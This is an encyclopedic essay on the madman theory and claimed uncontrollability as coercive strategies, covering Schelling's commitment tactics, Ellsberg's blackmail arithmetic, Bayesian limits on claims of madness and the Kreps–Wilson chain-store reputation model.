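# Madman theory and claimed uncontrollability as coercive strategy

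## Threats, credibility and the claim not to be in control

US president Richard Nixon reportedly used the name "madman theory" for a plan to frighten North Vietnam into peace talks. Under this plan, his aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they could not restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), by the political scientist Roseanne McManus, takes Nixon's remark from the 1978 memoirs of his aide H. R. Haldeman. It uses the name more broadly for the argument that a leader can gain from seeming mad when bargaining under threat of force.

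The plan was an answer to an older problem, which nuclear weapons made acute. A threat to start a war that would ruin both sides is hard to believe, because a sane leader would presumably back down rather than destroy his own country. His opponent can work this out in advance and ignore the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, while he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. The troops were the same, so the doubt was about whether an American president would choose to risk so much for somebody else's territory. If he seemed unable or unwilling to weigh that risk, the doubt might go away.

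### What a threat needs

Credibility is the target's belief that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target does not comply. A bluff can therefore be credible, and sincerity alone does not make a threat credible. The harm that the threatener would suffer by carrying out the threat matters only to the extent that it affects the target's belief. Schelling notes that people cross busy streets against the lights and stop trucks by walking in front of them, though the pedestrian would come off far worse in a collision. *Credible commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, likewise rejects the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the target more than it hurts the threatener.

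For a threat to work, the target must believe both the threat and the assurance, stated or implied, that the harm will not follow if he complies. A gunman who tells someone to stop or be shot relies on that person to believe that stopping will keep him alive. If the target expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop and may have a reason to shoot first. Schelling gives an example from home. When he warned one of his children that bad behaviour would make him angry, another would point out that "Daddy's mad already", and the warning lost its effect because good behaviour could no longer prevent his anger.

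Deterrence means threatening someone so that they do not act, and compellence means threatening someone so that they do. Schelling, who coined "compellence" for want of a better word, explains the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the next driver must decide whether to hit him. To compel, a driver has to head for a parked car and make its owner move out of the way. He must be going too fast to stop while still leaving the owner enough time to get clear, which is much harder to arrange.

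Unlike a deterrent threat, which can stand indefinitely, a compellent threat needs a deadline and some definition of how much compliance is enough. It is also harder to assure the target that compliance will end the demands, because someone who has just moved back a mile under threat may well expect to be told to move back another. Nixon's reported plan was compellence, the more difficult kind, since he wanted North Vietnam to come to terms.

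### Chicken and the steering wheel

The usual model for such contests is the game of chicken. Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, described it as a sport of "youthful degenerates" and compared it to "brinkmanship", the policy of US secretary of state John Foster Dulles. Two drivers race towards each other on a long straight road, each with his wheels on the white line, and the first to swerve loses. The model is still in use, as in *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), which analyses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

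In the table, each cell gives driver A's payoff first and driver B's second. The figures are conventional and stand for nothing measured.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A is going to drive straight, B does better to swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. If A is going to swerve, B does better to drive straight and gain 1. The same holds for A. There are therefore two stable outcomes in which each driver makes a definite choice, each with one driver swerving and the other driving straight. The table doesn't determine which driver swerves, because that depends on what each expects of the other. With these figures, B does better to swerve if he thinks the chance that A will drive straight is above one in ten, a threshold called B's critical risk.

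Suppose A simply announces that he will drive straight whatever happens. B has little reason to believe him, because if B also drives straight, A will have to choose at the last moment between −1 and −10, and he will swerve.

Now suppose that A pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone and B must choose between −1 and −10. B swerves, and A gets +1. A has won by destroying the option that B was counting on him to use. The move is sane, provided that B saw it and still has his own wheel. If B was looking the other way, his expectations are unchanged and A has only lost his means of escape. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they both die. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a slower version of the same problem, in which two people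 bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives.

Armies have long burned the bridges behind them so that they cannot retreat, which forces an enemy who hoped they would run to reconsider. Gandhi's followers stopped trains by lying down on the tracks. Schelling explains why such a protest can work with the example of a man lying in front of a bulldozer. If the bulldozer can stop faster than the man can get up, there comes a point when only the driver can prevent his death. Schelling uses a legal term for this, the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident. When both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has left that chance to the other.

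### Saying it and doing it

Throwing out the steering wheel is a commitment, because the driver actually removes one of his later options instead of only claiming to. A person can also commit by penalising an option, which is more common in ordinary life. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can take $16,000 or keep the house.

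Even this commitment has a weakness. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. When another person can undo a commitment, its firmness depends on how unwilling that person is to bargain or how hard he is to reach.

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty, binds no one and cannot be checked. The driver who keeps his wheel but shouts to B that he has thrown it away is using cheap talk, at least if B cannot see into the car. If the shout worked, every driver would use it, whether or not he still had a wheel, and B would learn nothing from it.

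Declarations can still commit the speaker in some settings. Schelling points out that a public statement may by itself commit a buyer who would suffer an intolerable loss of reputation by going back on it. Something similar can happen inside a government. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat a nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, and would make a "full retaliatory response". Schelling thought this conflicted with Kennedy's own doctrine of matching the response to the provocation, but that saying it must still have made such a response somewhat more likely, because officials would have read the speech as policy. The announcement was therefore a much weaker commitment than actually giving up control, but a stronger one than a bare assertion.

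The same devices can protect the person under threat. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This gave the pirates less reason to expect payment, though it seems cruel to their victims. According to Schelling, the secret ballot works by taking away voters' power to prove how they voted. Intimidating them is then useless because they can't show that they obeyed.

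### Three claims that look alike

A New Statesman article on the game of chicken mentions two ways in which it could be rational to appear irrational. A driver might pretend to be drunk, or he might throw the steering wheel out of the window. The two are only loosely related, because a drunk driver may still swerve, though perhaps too late, while a driver without a steering wheel cannot swerve even if he is sober. Much of the confusion about madman theory comes from treating such different claims as the same.

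Someone who says "I value this more than my life" is making a claim about what they want. A man who spends ten thousand pounds on lawyers to keep a strip of garden worth five hundred is a milder example. His sums may be right, given that he cares about the strip, or about beating his neighbour, far more than most people would. A neighbour who knows this can predict what he will do. McManus calls rational calculation from such unusual values "extreme preferences", and notes that game theorists would not consider it irrational.

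Schelling's favourite example comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a small chemist walks past the London police unharmed because he carries a bomb in his jacket and keeps his hand on the trigger. The chemist explains that the bomb alone would not protect him, and that the police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. He is right, because he still has to decide to press the trigger, so his safety depends on what the police think of his character. A bomb that went off whenever his grip loosened would be closer to the missing steering wheel, because it could explode without his deciding to set it off.

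Someone who says "I do not weigh consequences" is making a claim about how they decide. McManus calls deciding this way deviation from consequence-based decision-making. An everyday example is a motorist who gets out to fight anyone who honks at him and regrets it a minute later. Other drivers may learn not to honk, but they cannot be sure what he will do, because on a good day he does nothing.

A person who seems not to be in control may be hard to threaten as well as frightening, because a threat works only on someone who understands it and can act on it. Schelling compares threatening Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian leader of the early 1950s, to threatening a new puppy. Mossadegh wore pajamas, reportedly wept, and left British and American diplomats unsure whether he had even understood their warnings.

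Claimed uncontrollability is a statement that nobody can make the speaker, or the person or machine being described, change course. Examples are "I cannot stop it" and "I cannot restrain him". A shop assistant makes such a claim when she says that the till does not allow discounts. She may be reasonable, and may even agree that the price is too high, but if she is telling the truth there is no point in arguing with her. The claim does not require anyone to be mad. It is a claim of fact, and the listener can sometimes test it, for example by asking for the manager.

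The target of a threat often cannot check whether the person making it has really given up control. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Harriman had no way of inspecting the mechanism, and Schelling suspected that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington at the time.

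The message Nixon reportedly wanted to send combines a claim about his values (he is obsessed with communism), one about his impulses (he is angry), and one about control (his aides cannot stop him). Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so an opponent might be sure that the president hates communism and still doubt that his aides are powerless to stop him.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called tactics of this kind the "rationality of irrationality". His definition, from *On Escalation* (1965) and reprinted in a Hudson Institute selection of his writings, covers any case in which irrational conduct, or the expectation of it, brings a rational advantage.

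McManus traces the strategy of feigning madness to Niccolò Machiavelli, who headed a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (book 3, chapter 2) with the advice that it is sometimes very wise to simulate madness. Machiavelli's example is Junius Brutus, who he says played the fool under the kings of Rome so that he could live in safety, attract less notice and wait for a chance to overthrow them. Brutus wanted the king to think him harmless, whereas Nixon reportedly planned to use the same pretence to appear dangerous.

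Scholars disagree about whether the reversed version works. Daniel Ellsberg, another nuclear strategist, argued in a 1959 lecture that a blackmailer whose victim believes he is mad can win concessions that a sane one could not. A sceptic would answer that a rational opponent knows what the blackmailer stands to gain by pretending to be mad, and should therefore ignore the act. McManus holds that perceived madness, whether or not it is real, can help or harm a leader depending on the kind of madness the opponent believes in.

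## The case that seeming mad wins concessions

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior fellow at Harvard, gave a series of public lectures in Boston titled "The Art of Coercion". The United States and the Soviet Union were in a standoff over Berlin at the time. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, his fourth lecture described the standoff as a diplomatic war in which each side had to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to fight.

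In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity, in which one person uses threats to influence what another chooses. In his model, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the result or punish the victim. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, which makes the threat hard to believe.

Ellsberg lists four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, as the driver does by throwing out his steering wheel. He can stake something he would lose by backing down, as the house buyer does with his bet. He can leave the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be. Or he can appear irrational, if he is not already irrational as Hitler was.

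Ellsberg argues that a small chance of a terrible harm can be reason enough to give in. A reputation for madness can therefore win concessions even though it rarely makes harm as certain as throwing out the steering wheel does for a driver, who is then almost certain to crash if the other car keeps coming.

### How small a chance is enough

Suppose that complying would cost the target L and that the threatened harm would cost it W. If the target resists and the threatener does nothing, it loses nothing. Let p stand for the target's estimate of the chance that he will punish resistance. Resisting then costs the target p × W on average. Complying costs L for certain, as long as the target trusts the assurance that the harm will not follow. The target therefore does better to comply when

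p × W > L, which is the same as p > L/W.

The ratio L/W is the target's critical risk. If the chance that the threat will be carried out is higher than this, the target does better to give in. If L is 1 and W is 100, the critical risk is 1%, so the target does better to give in even if it is 98% sure that the threatener is bluffing.

Doubts about the threatener's sanity strengthen his threat by raising p. Suppose the target believes that a sane threatener would never carry out the threat and that a mad one certainly would. Then p is the chance that he is mad. Suppose also that strange behaviour has raised that chance from zero to 2%. The table below keeps the cost of complying at 1 and varies the harm. The figures are invented.

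| Cost of the threatened harm (W) | Critical risk (L/W) | Average cost of resisting if p is 2% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.04 | Resist |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2 | Resist |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | Comply |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 | Comply |

The same slight doubt is enough to win the concession when the harm is 100 or more, but makes no difference when it is 10 or less. A shopkeeper would hardly hand over ten pounds to avoid a one-in-fifty chance that an odd customer would break a twenty-pound window. Small harms also tend to involve little loss to the person making the threat, so a sane person may be quite willing to inflict them. Seeming mad adds little to a threat that people already believe.

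This arithmetic also limits what a blackmailer can ask for. If there is a 2% chance of a harm worth 100, the target should concede anything worth up to 2 and refuse a demand worth 3. To get more, the blackmailer has to seem madder or threaten something worse. Nuclear weapons made far worse threats possible, which is probably why the argument took shape in the 1950s.

The critical risk can also be low because the victim loses little by complying. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a reprinted column by the economics writer Tim Harford about Ellsberg's lecture, describes an elderly woman who walked into a bank in December 1958 and put a glass of clear liquid on the counter. Her note to the teller said that it was acid and that she would throw it unless she got money. The teller could have reasoned that the woman would gain nothing by throwing it except a longer prison sentence, but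 filled a bag with money anyway. When the police caught the woman at a later robbery, the glass turned out to hold tap water.

Harford draws two lessons from this story. The teller had little to lose by handing over someone else's money. And a grandmother who robs a bank is already clearly unusual, so even small doubts about her sanity have a large effect. The story is weak evidence that seeming mad works, because the first lesson alone might explain the outcome. Another robber of the period carried out two hold-ups with only a polite note. Banks responded by installing locks and alarms that staff could not override, which made tellers less able to comply.

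A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the quantities in the formula. If the critical risk is 1%, a leader who puts the chance of war at 0.5% should resist and one who puts it at 2% should comply, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could show which estimate is right. Ellsberg accepted this and concluded that, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, successful blackmail is an art and logic alone cannot supply the answer.

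Frightening the target can also endanger the person who does it. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper based on the third lecture, considers two nuclear powers that can each strike or wait. Waiting is better as long as an enemy attack seems unlikely, but above some estimated chance of attack, striking first becomes the less terrible option. A leader who seems mad might therefore provoke a first strike instead of winning a concession, if the opponent comes to doubt that conceding will keep it safe.

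### Two ways to be convincingly mad

Ellsberg gave his lecture "The Political Uses of Madness" on 26 March 1959. McManus calls it the first and most complete statement of madman theory. In it, Ellsberg describes a blackmailer who threatens another state with a war that would do great harm to both, and identifies two beliefs about the blackmailer that would make him "convincingly mad".

A blackmailer can seem mad by being unpredictable. The target comes to think that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". It doesn't need a theory about why he would start a ruinous war, as long as it has seen him do enough inexplicable things that it can't rule one out. The chance that a sane opponent would start such a war might be practically zero, but unpredictability raises the target's estimate to at least 1%. In the example where L is 1 and W is 100, the critical risk is exactly 1%,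 so a slightly higher estimate would be enough to make the target comply.

As with any threat, the floor helps him only if the target thinks that complying will make the war less likely.

The other belief is that he has abnormal payoffs, which McManus calls extreme preferences. Suppose an ordinary blackmailer would lose 100 by going to war and 1 by accepting the target's refusal. If the target refuses, he is better off accepting it, and the target knows this. Now suppose he regards anything short of total victory as a loss of 200. He will then choose war, where he loses only 100. He will also choose war if he doesn't care about the losses it brings, because he would still mind losing 1. Ellsberg thought these were the most useful attitudes for a blackmailer to seem to have.

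If the target is sure that he has such values, p rises almost to 1. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that he has them, p is about 5%, still well above the critical risk in the example. This belief also makes it clearer to the target that conceding will keep it safe, because a man who will fight only if he is refused has no reason to fight once he gets what he demanded.

Erratic behaviour on any subject may suggest that a leader is unpredictable. To persuade others that he values victory above survival, he would have to behave consistently, perhaps by making large sacrifices for the same cause over many years. If he tries to do both, he may weaken the impression of fixed purpose, since an unpredictable leader might also give up.

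### Rationality as a handicap

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) called Ellsberg's lectures a sign of progress on the theory of blackmail, but his own claim was broader than Ellsberg's. He argued that many of the qualities that make a person rational can be a handicap in a conflict, because an opponent can rely on a reasonable person to act reasonably.

One of his examples is a stranger at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10. Bloodshot eyes would improve his chances. Because the sum is small and the scene would be horrible, the householder doesn't need to be very sure that the man means it before paying.

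Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals threaten to cut their veins unless the staff let them do what they want. In *Arms and Influence*, long extracts of which appear in Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), he says that some threaten to set fire to their clothes and sometimes get their way. He suspected that such patients were very crazy, very wise or both. Like the little chemist's reputation in *The Secret Agent*, their apparent indifference to injury persuades others that a normal person's reasons for holding back do not apply to them. Like Mossadegh, they may also be hard to threaten, since punishment is unlikely to restrain someone who often loses control of himself. Schelling admitted that his stories about patients were second-hand, and he gives no count of how often the threats fail.

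Schelling treats rationality as a collection of abilities, and a person can lack one while having the others. Someone may have inconsistent values, miscalculate, be unable to receive messages, or be unable to control the people who act for him. It can be rational to give up one of these abilities on purpose. A person who fears extortion could drug himself, move somewhere nobody can reach him, or break the hand he signs cheques with, so that the extortionist would be threatening someone who could not pay.

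Union leaders use a milder version of this tactic, in which nobody is mad, when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation. Suppose they want $2 and expect the employer to offer $1.60. If they convince the members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2, they may lose their positions or their hold on the members if they accept such a deal. The employer then faces a strike that the leaders can no longer prevent, even though they created the danger. The leaders have made a real commitment if they have actually lost control of their members, rather than just claiming to have.

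Governments considered similar arrangements with nuclear weapons. According to Schelling, some people seriously proposed giving such weapons directly to German troops, because Soviet leaders would expect Germans to be less reluctant than Americans to use them early in a war. Others wanted presidents to delegate authority over the weapons to field commanders. Schelling thought part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think so. Nixon's reported message reversed these roles by presenting the president as the reckless one and his aides as unable to restrain him.

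Schelling also saw a use for occasional unreasonableness in deterrence. He described "salami tactics", in which an opponent advances by steps that are each too small to fight over. A child who has been told not to go in the water puts his feet in, then wades deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A state that responds only when it is worthwhile will lose a border in the same way. If it sometimes overreacts without warning, each small step carries some risk of a large penalty. Since the intruder gains so little from any one step, his critical risk (the highest risk he will accept) is low, and a rare overreaction may be enough to stop him.

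Schelling was less enthusiastic about feigned madness as a permanent policy. A government that has to look responsible in its foreign affairs can hardly keep seeming impetuous about its most important decisions. He remarked that Americans ought to get something less idiosyncratic for $50 billion a year of defence spending.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling says that a person must normally threaten that he will act, not merely that he may. Someone who says he may act admits that he will still have a choice, and his opponent can guess what he will choose. The exception is what Schelling calls "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not fully control whether the harm happens.

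His main example is a war that neither side decides to start. When the Soviet Union put pressure on another country, American forces went on alert, and Soviet forces might do the same. A false alarm, a mechanical failure or one officer's panic is more likely to set off a war when forces are on alert. Even if Soviet leaders were confident that no American president would choose nuclear war over the issue at hand, they still had reason to hold back, because their pressure raised the risk of an unintended war and stopping would lower it.

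Besides inflicting casualties and losses directly, a limited war has a similar effect, because each enlargement of the fighting makes it harder for the two sides to keep control. Schelling therefore compared the American army in Europe to a series of trip wires, each connected to a device that might or might not go off, with the chance of an explosion growing as the Soviets advanced. Others had described the army as a single trip wire that would set off general war if the Soviets crossed it.

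This offers a way around the problem that no sane leader would carry out a ruinous threat. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and a disputed territory is worth 10 to its defender and 2 to an attacker. The defender cannot credibly threaten certain war, because he would lose 100 to save 10. But he can sanely take a step that carries a one-in-twenty chance of war, because his expected loss is 5, less than the 10 he stands to save. The attacker's critical risk, the highest chance of war he would accept, is 2/100, or 2%, so a shared risk of 5% is enough to make him stop.

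If the territory were worth 10 to both, each would tolerate a risk of up to 10%, and the numbers would not determine who backed down first. Schelling calls this a contest of nerves. A leader with a reputation for not minding war would have an advantage, since his opponent would expect him to tolerate more risk.

Schelling used the figure of one in twenty to make a different point, about threats that fail because a government has misjudged its enemy. The enemy may be more committed than he seemed, or unable to stop his own allies in time. A government that threatened certain war must then fight it or show that it was bluffing, but one that threatened a one-in-twenty risk of war can carry out its threat in full and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. If war does not come, the enemy has little reason to think the risk was imaginary, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette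 is little reason to think the game is safe.

The threatener cannot create such a risk by announcing it. He would achieve little by declaring that he was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today. He has to do something that makes events harder to control, such as sending more troops, bringing in new weapons or allying with a headstrong state.

Schelling compares this kind of brinkmanship to two climbers roped together near a cliff. If the edge is sharp and the ground firm, one climber can walk right up to it without frightening his partner, who knows that the climber would have to jump to go over and that he does not want to die. But if the ground slopes gradually and unevenly towards the drop, neither can tell exactly where a foot will slip. A climber who moves down that slope may fall despite his best efforts and drag his partner with him. His partner therefore has good reason to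 give him what he wants so that he will come back up, even if the partner is sure that the climber is sane and wants to live.

A climber who pretends to be suicidal can threaten his companion only while the companion believes the act. If he stays on firm ground, he is never in danger himself. A climber who is actually on the slope doesn't need to pretend, because his companion can see where he is standing, and the threat survives even if they discuss it calmly. But he really is risking his life for as long as he stays there, whether or not the tactic is working. He can also offer a better assurance than a madman can, because both climbers become safer when he climbs back.

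In practice the two can overlap. Schelling lists madness, along with panic and mischief, among the things that could start an accidental war. A leader who really is unstable adds to the risk that both sides share, and so does an officer whose instability nobody has noticed. Pretending to be unstable does not add to that risk directly, but the performance may raise it by putting other people's forces on alert.

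### A warning about adversaries

Ellsberg later told McManus by email that he had described the strategy to warn about how adversaries of the United States might behave. In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he wrote that he had never expected it to appeal to an American leader, "nor be remotely advisable under any circumstances". He also did not believe Nixon had taken the idea from him.

These statements come more than half a century after the lectures, when Ellsberg had reason to distance himself from a strategy associated with Nixon. But they fit the lectures, in which his example of a leader who gained from irrationality was Hitler. The warning could be right even if a sane leader could not use the tactic because no one would believe he was mad. A state that faces a real madman with a terrible weapon may still have to take a 2% risk seriously.

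## The case that a rational opponent ignores the claim

Ellsberg's arithmetic shows that a 2% suspicion of madness can be enough to win a concession, but not how a sane leader could create that suspicion. If he said he was mad, or sent his aides to say it, his opponent would realize that a madman might say this, but so would any sane leader who hoped to gain from it. Since most leaders are sane, the claim would give the opponent little reason to suspect madness.

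Critics deny that claiming to be mad can convince an opponent. They can still agree that madness is frightening and that an opponent who believed in it would be right to give in. Similarly, if referees call every job candidate outstanding, an employer learns nothing about a particular candidate from that praise, even if he is outstanding.

### When everyone makes the same claim

Suppose that, before anyone speaks, the target thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the leader threatening it is mad. The target does better to comply if the chance that the threat will be carried out is above 1%, its critical risk. A mad leader would certainly carry out the threat and a sane one never would. Assume for now that mad leaders always say they are mad.

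If 5 of 1,000 such leaders are mad, and the 995 sane ones also claim to be, the target hears the same claim from all 1,000. The chance that a given leader is mad is still 0.5%, so the target resists, just as it would have if no leader had made the claim.

The claim can raise the target's belief only if some sane leaders do not make it. Let s be the share of sane leaders who do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a leader who claims to be mad really is:

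0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × s)

| Share of sane leaders who claim to be mad | Claimants per 1,000 leaders | Chance that a claimant is mad | Target's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.5% | Resist |
| 75% | 751 | 0.67% | Resist |
| 50% | 503 | 0.995% | Resist, just |
| 25% | 254 | 2% | Comply |
| 5% | 55 | 9% | Comply |

If 495 of the 995 sane leaders make the claim and the other 500 keep quiet, 5 of the 500 claimants are mad, so an opponent puts the risk that a claimant is mad at the critical 1%. The claim therefore works only if about half of the sane leaders choose not to make it.

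If leaders lose nothing by claiming to be mad, sane leaders have no reason to hold back. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 leaders are mad and that only 200 of the sane ones also make the claim. The target would give in to all 205 claimants, and the other 795 leaders would notice that they could win the same concession by making the claim too. Once more than 495 sane leaders were making it, the target would stop giving in to anyone.

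Real madmen may also be less likely than impostors to claim madness, since many presumably think they are sane. If all sane leaders made the claim but only half of mad leaders did, a claimant would have about a 0.25% chance of being mad. The target could then treat the claim as slight evidence of sanity.

The same reasoning applies to a leader who says that he cannot stop his generals or that his missiles will launch automatically. If leaders who have control make this claim as often as leaders who do not, the target should not change its estimate of whether this leader has control.

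Now suppose the target starts with a suspicion of 2% instead of 0.5%. If everyone makes the claim, the suspicion stays at 2%, which is above the critical risk, so the target complies, as it would have without the claim. The concession comes from whatever caused the initial suspicion, such as the leader's past conduct. The leader may well think his speech worked, and so may a historian who sees a threat followed by a concession.

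A leader might still be unwise to stop claiming to be mad, even if a rational opponent ignores the claim. If every leader in his position makes it, the target may assume that one who doesn't is sane. Similarly, an employer who is used to references that call every candidate "outstanding" might think less of a candidate whose reference left the word out.

### What could hold a sane leader back

A claim of madness can be evidence of madness if making it harms sane leaders. Suppose a sane leader loses 1 unit by making the claim, because it alarms his allies, and gains 4 if the target concedes. Mad leaders do not mind the loss. If the target gave in to every claimant, all the sane leaders would make the claim, and the target's belief that a claimant is mad would fall back to 0.5%. If the target never gave in, no sane leader would make the claim, and the few leaders who still did would all be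 mad.

The stable outcome lies in between. The target gives in to a quarter of the claimants, so a sane leader who makes the claim gains 1 on average and loses 1 by making it. Exactly 495 sane leaders make it, which puts the target's belief that a claimant is mad at the critical risk. The target now learns something from the claim, but the sane leaders who make it are no better off than those who keep quiet. If making the claim meant losing more than 4, sane leaders would have nothing to gain from it, so only mad leaders would make it and the target would believe them all.

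Similarly, a leader whose aides later admit that he was acting may find that nobody takes his next threat seriously. This risk is a weak deterrent to bluffing if the bluff is exposed late. The elderly bank robber in Harford's story had already been paid once before her bluff was exposed.

Verification is more effective where it is possible, as when a driver throws out his steering wheel in full view. A government could in principle let foreign experts inspect an automatic launch system, though this might teach them how to disable it. Nobody can inspect a leader's mind in the same way. McManus points out that two psychologists who analyse the same person quite often reach different conclusions, and that diagnosis from a distance is even harder.

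A leader who can't prove his state of mind can still act in ways that a sane person would normally avoid. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this is worth doing.

### A reputation that the owner must defend

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes the owner of a chain of shops who wants to keep competitors out. In each town, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens one, the owner can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

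| | Rival's payoff | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival opens, owner gives way | b | 0 |
| Rival opens, owner fights | b − 1 | −1 |

If the chance of a price war is q, the rival earns b − q on average by opening. He therefore opens if q is below b and stays out if q is above it, so b is his critical risk.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the owner is an ordinary businessman, he gains nothing by fighting the first few rivals to frighten the rest. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so he will give way, and the last rival will open whatever has happened before. A price war in the second-last town would therefore achieve nothing, so he will give way there too. The same reasoning works back to the first town. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because it seems so unlike how real firms behave.

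Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the rivals think there is a small chance, p, that the owner enjoys price wars. Such an owner gets 0 from fighting and −1 from giving way, so he always fights. He has what McManus calls extreme preferences. An ordinary owner can now gain by imitating him.

We can work out how much the owner can gain by starting with the last town. The ordinary owner gives way there, so the chance of a fight is just p, and the rival stays out only if p is above b.

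Suppose that two towns are left, p is below b, and the rival opens. If an ordinary owner always fought at this point, the last rival would learn nothing from a fight. He would still put the chance of a violent owner at p and would open. If an ordinary owner never fought, the last rival would take a fight as proof that the owner was violent and would stay out, so an ordinary owner would want to fight. An ordinary owner therefore fights some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's estimate of that chance from p to b.

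By Bayes' rule, the suspicion after a fight is p divided by the total chance of a fight. For this to equal b, the total chance of a fight must be p/b. The second-last rival stays out if this is above b, which is the same as p being above b². With three towns left, a fight has to raise the suspicion to b², so the chance of a fight is p/b² and the threshold is b³. In general, when n towns are left, the next rival stays out if

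p > bⁿ.

When b is one half, the thresholds fall quickly.

| Towns left | Suspicion needed to keep the next rival out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

A 0.5% suspicion was too small for the 1,000 leaders to exploit by talking. In the chain-store game, where the critical risk is much higher, the same suspicion is enough to deter rivals as long as at least eight towns are left.

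Kreps and Wilson trace a game in which b is one half and the rivals start with a 10% suspicion that the owner is not ordinary. No rival opens while four or more towns are left. If one opened with five or more left, even an ordinary owner would certainly fight him. With three left, the chance of a fight falls to 40% and the rival opens. An ordinary owner then fights with a probability of one in three. If he fights, the suspicion rises to 25% and the next rival may open or stay out. If he gives way, everyone knows he is ordinary and the last two rivals open, the last one even if the owner fought the one before him.

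The ordinary owner must therefore really be willing to fight. Early in the game he would lose 1 by fighting a challenger, but he would lose far more by letting every later rival in. Rivals can work this out and stay away, so he may collect his profits for years without fighting or saying a word. If he retreats once, he no longer deters them. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, and they think its fragility is part of what makes it powerful.

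The owner might deter even rivals who have no doubts about him. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the observation that each rival might know the owner is ordinary but be unsure whether the others know it. The owner might then fight to impress the others, which gives each rival a reason to stay out. By the same logic, a leader's reputation for madness might survive even if every foreign ministry privately thought he was acting.

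The owner must also care about the future. If he values next year's money at less than 1/(a + 1) of this year's, he gives way to the first challenger, and the threshold goes back to b, however many towns are left. When a is 2, that means valuing a pound next year at less than about 33 pence now. A leader who expects to lose office soon may be in a similar position.

Nuclear threats fit the model badly. With a critical risk of 1%, two encounters would in principle be enough to make a 0.01% suspicion effective. But a critical risk that low usually means that the threatened harm is enormous, and the threatener must be willing to inflict it now for the sake of later encounters. The shop owner survives his price war and profits from it in the next town, but a leader who starts a nuclear war to protect his reputation may have no later encounters in which to benefit from it. He can fight smaller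 wars instead, but the stakes are the same in every town of the model, so the model gives no reason to think that a reputation earned in small wars would make a nuclear threat believable.

Kreps and Wilson were cautious about their own result. They suspected that a theorist could reach almost any conclusion by choosing the right small doubt to give the rivals, and they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." In their model, the rivals suspect that the owner might be someone who always fights. If they instead suspected that he flew into rages at random, a price war would be weaker evidence of what he would do in the next town.

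### When both sides hold out

The threatener's opponent can also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival who meets the owner repeatedly and may be the type who would open a shop even if a price war were certain. An ordinary rival then has a reason to imitate that type, just as an ordinary owner has a reason to imitate a violent one.

The two then play a drawn-out game of chicken. In each round, an ordinary player gives in with a small probability and otherwise holds out for another round. Each round costs both players money, but whoever gives in first also loses all the later rounds. If the owner instead faces a series of rivals who each play once, the fight mostly disappears, because a rival with no future encounters has little reason to pretend.

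Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied the same problem in bargaining over a fixed sum. Their "irrational" bargainer demands a particular share, accepts that much or more, and always rejects anything less. He may just be following a convention or a rule of thumb, so he need not be mad in the ordinary sense. A rational bargainer can imitate him by making the same demand and refusing to move.

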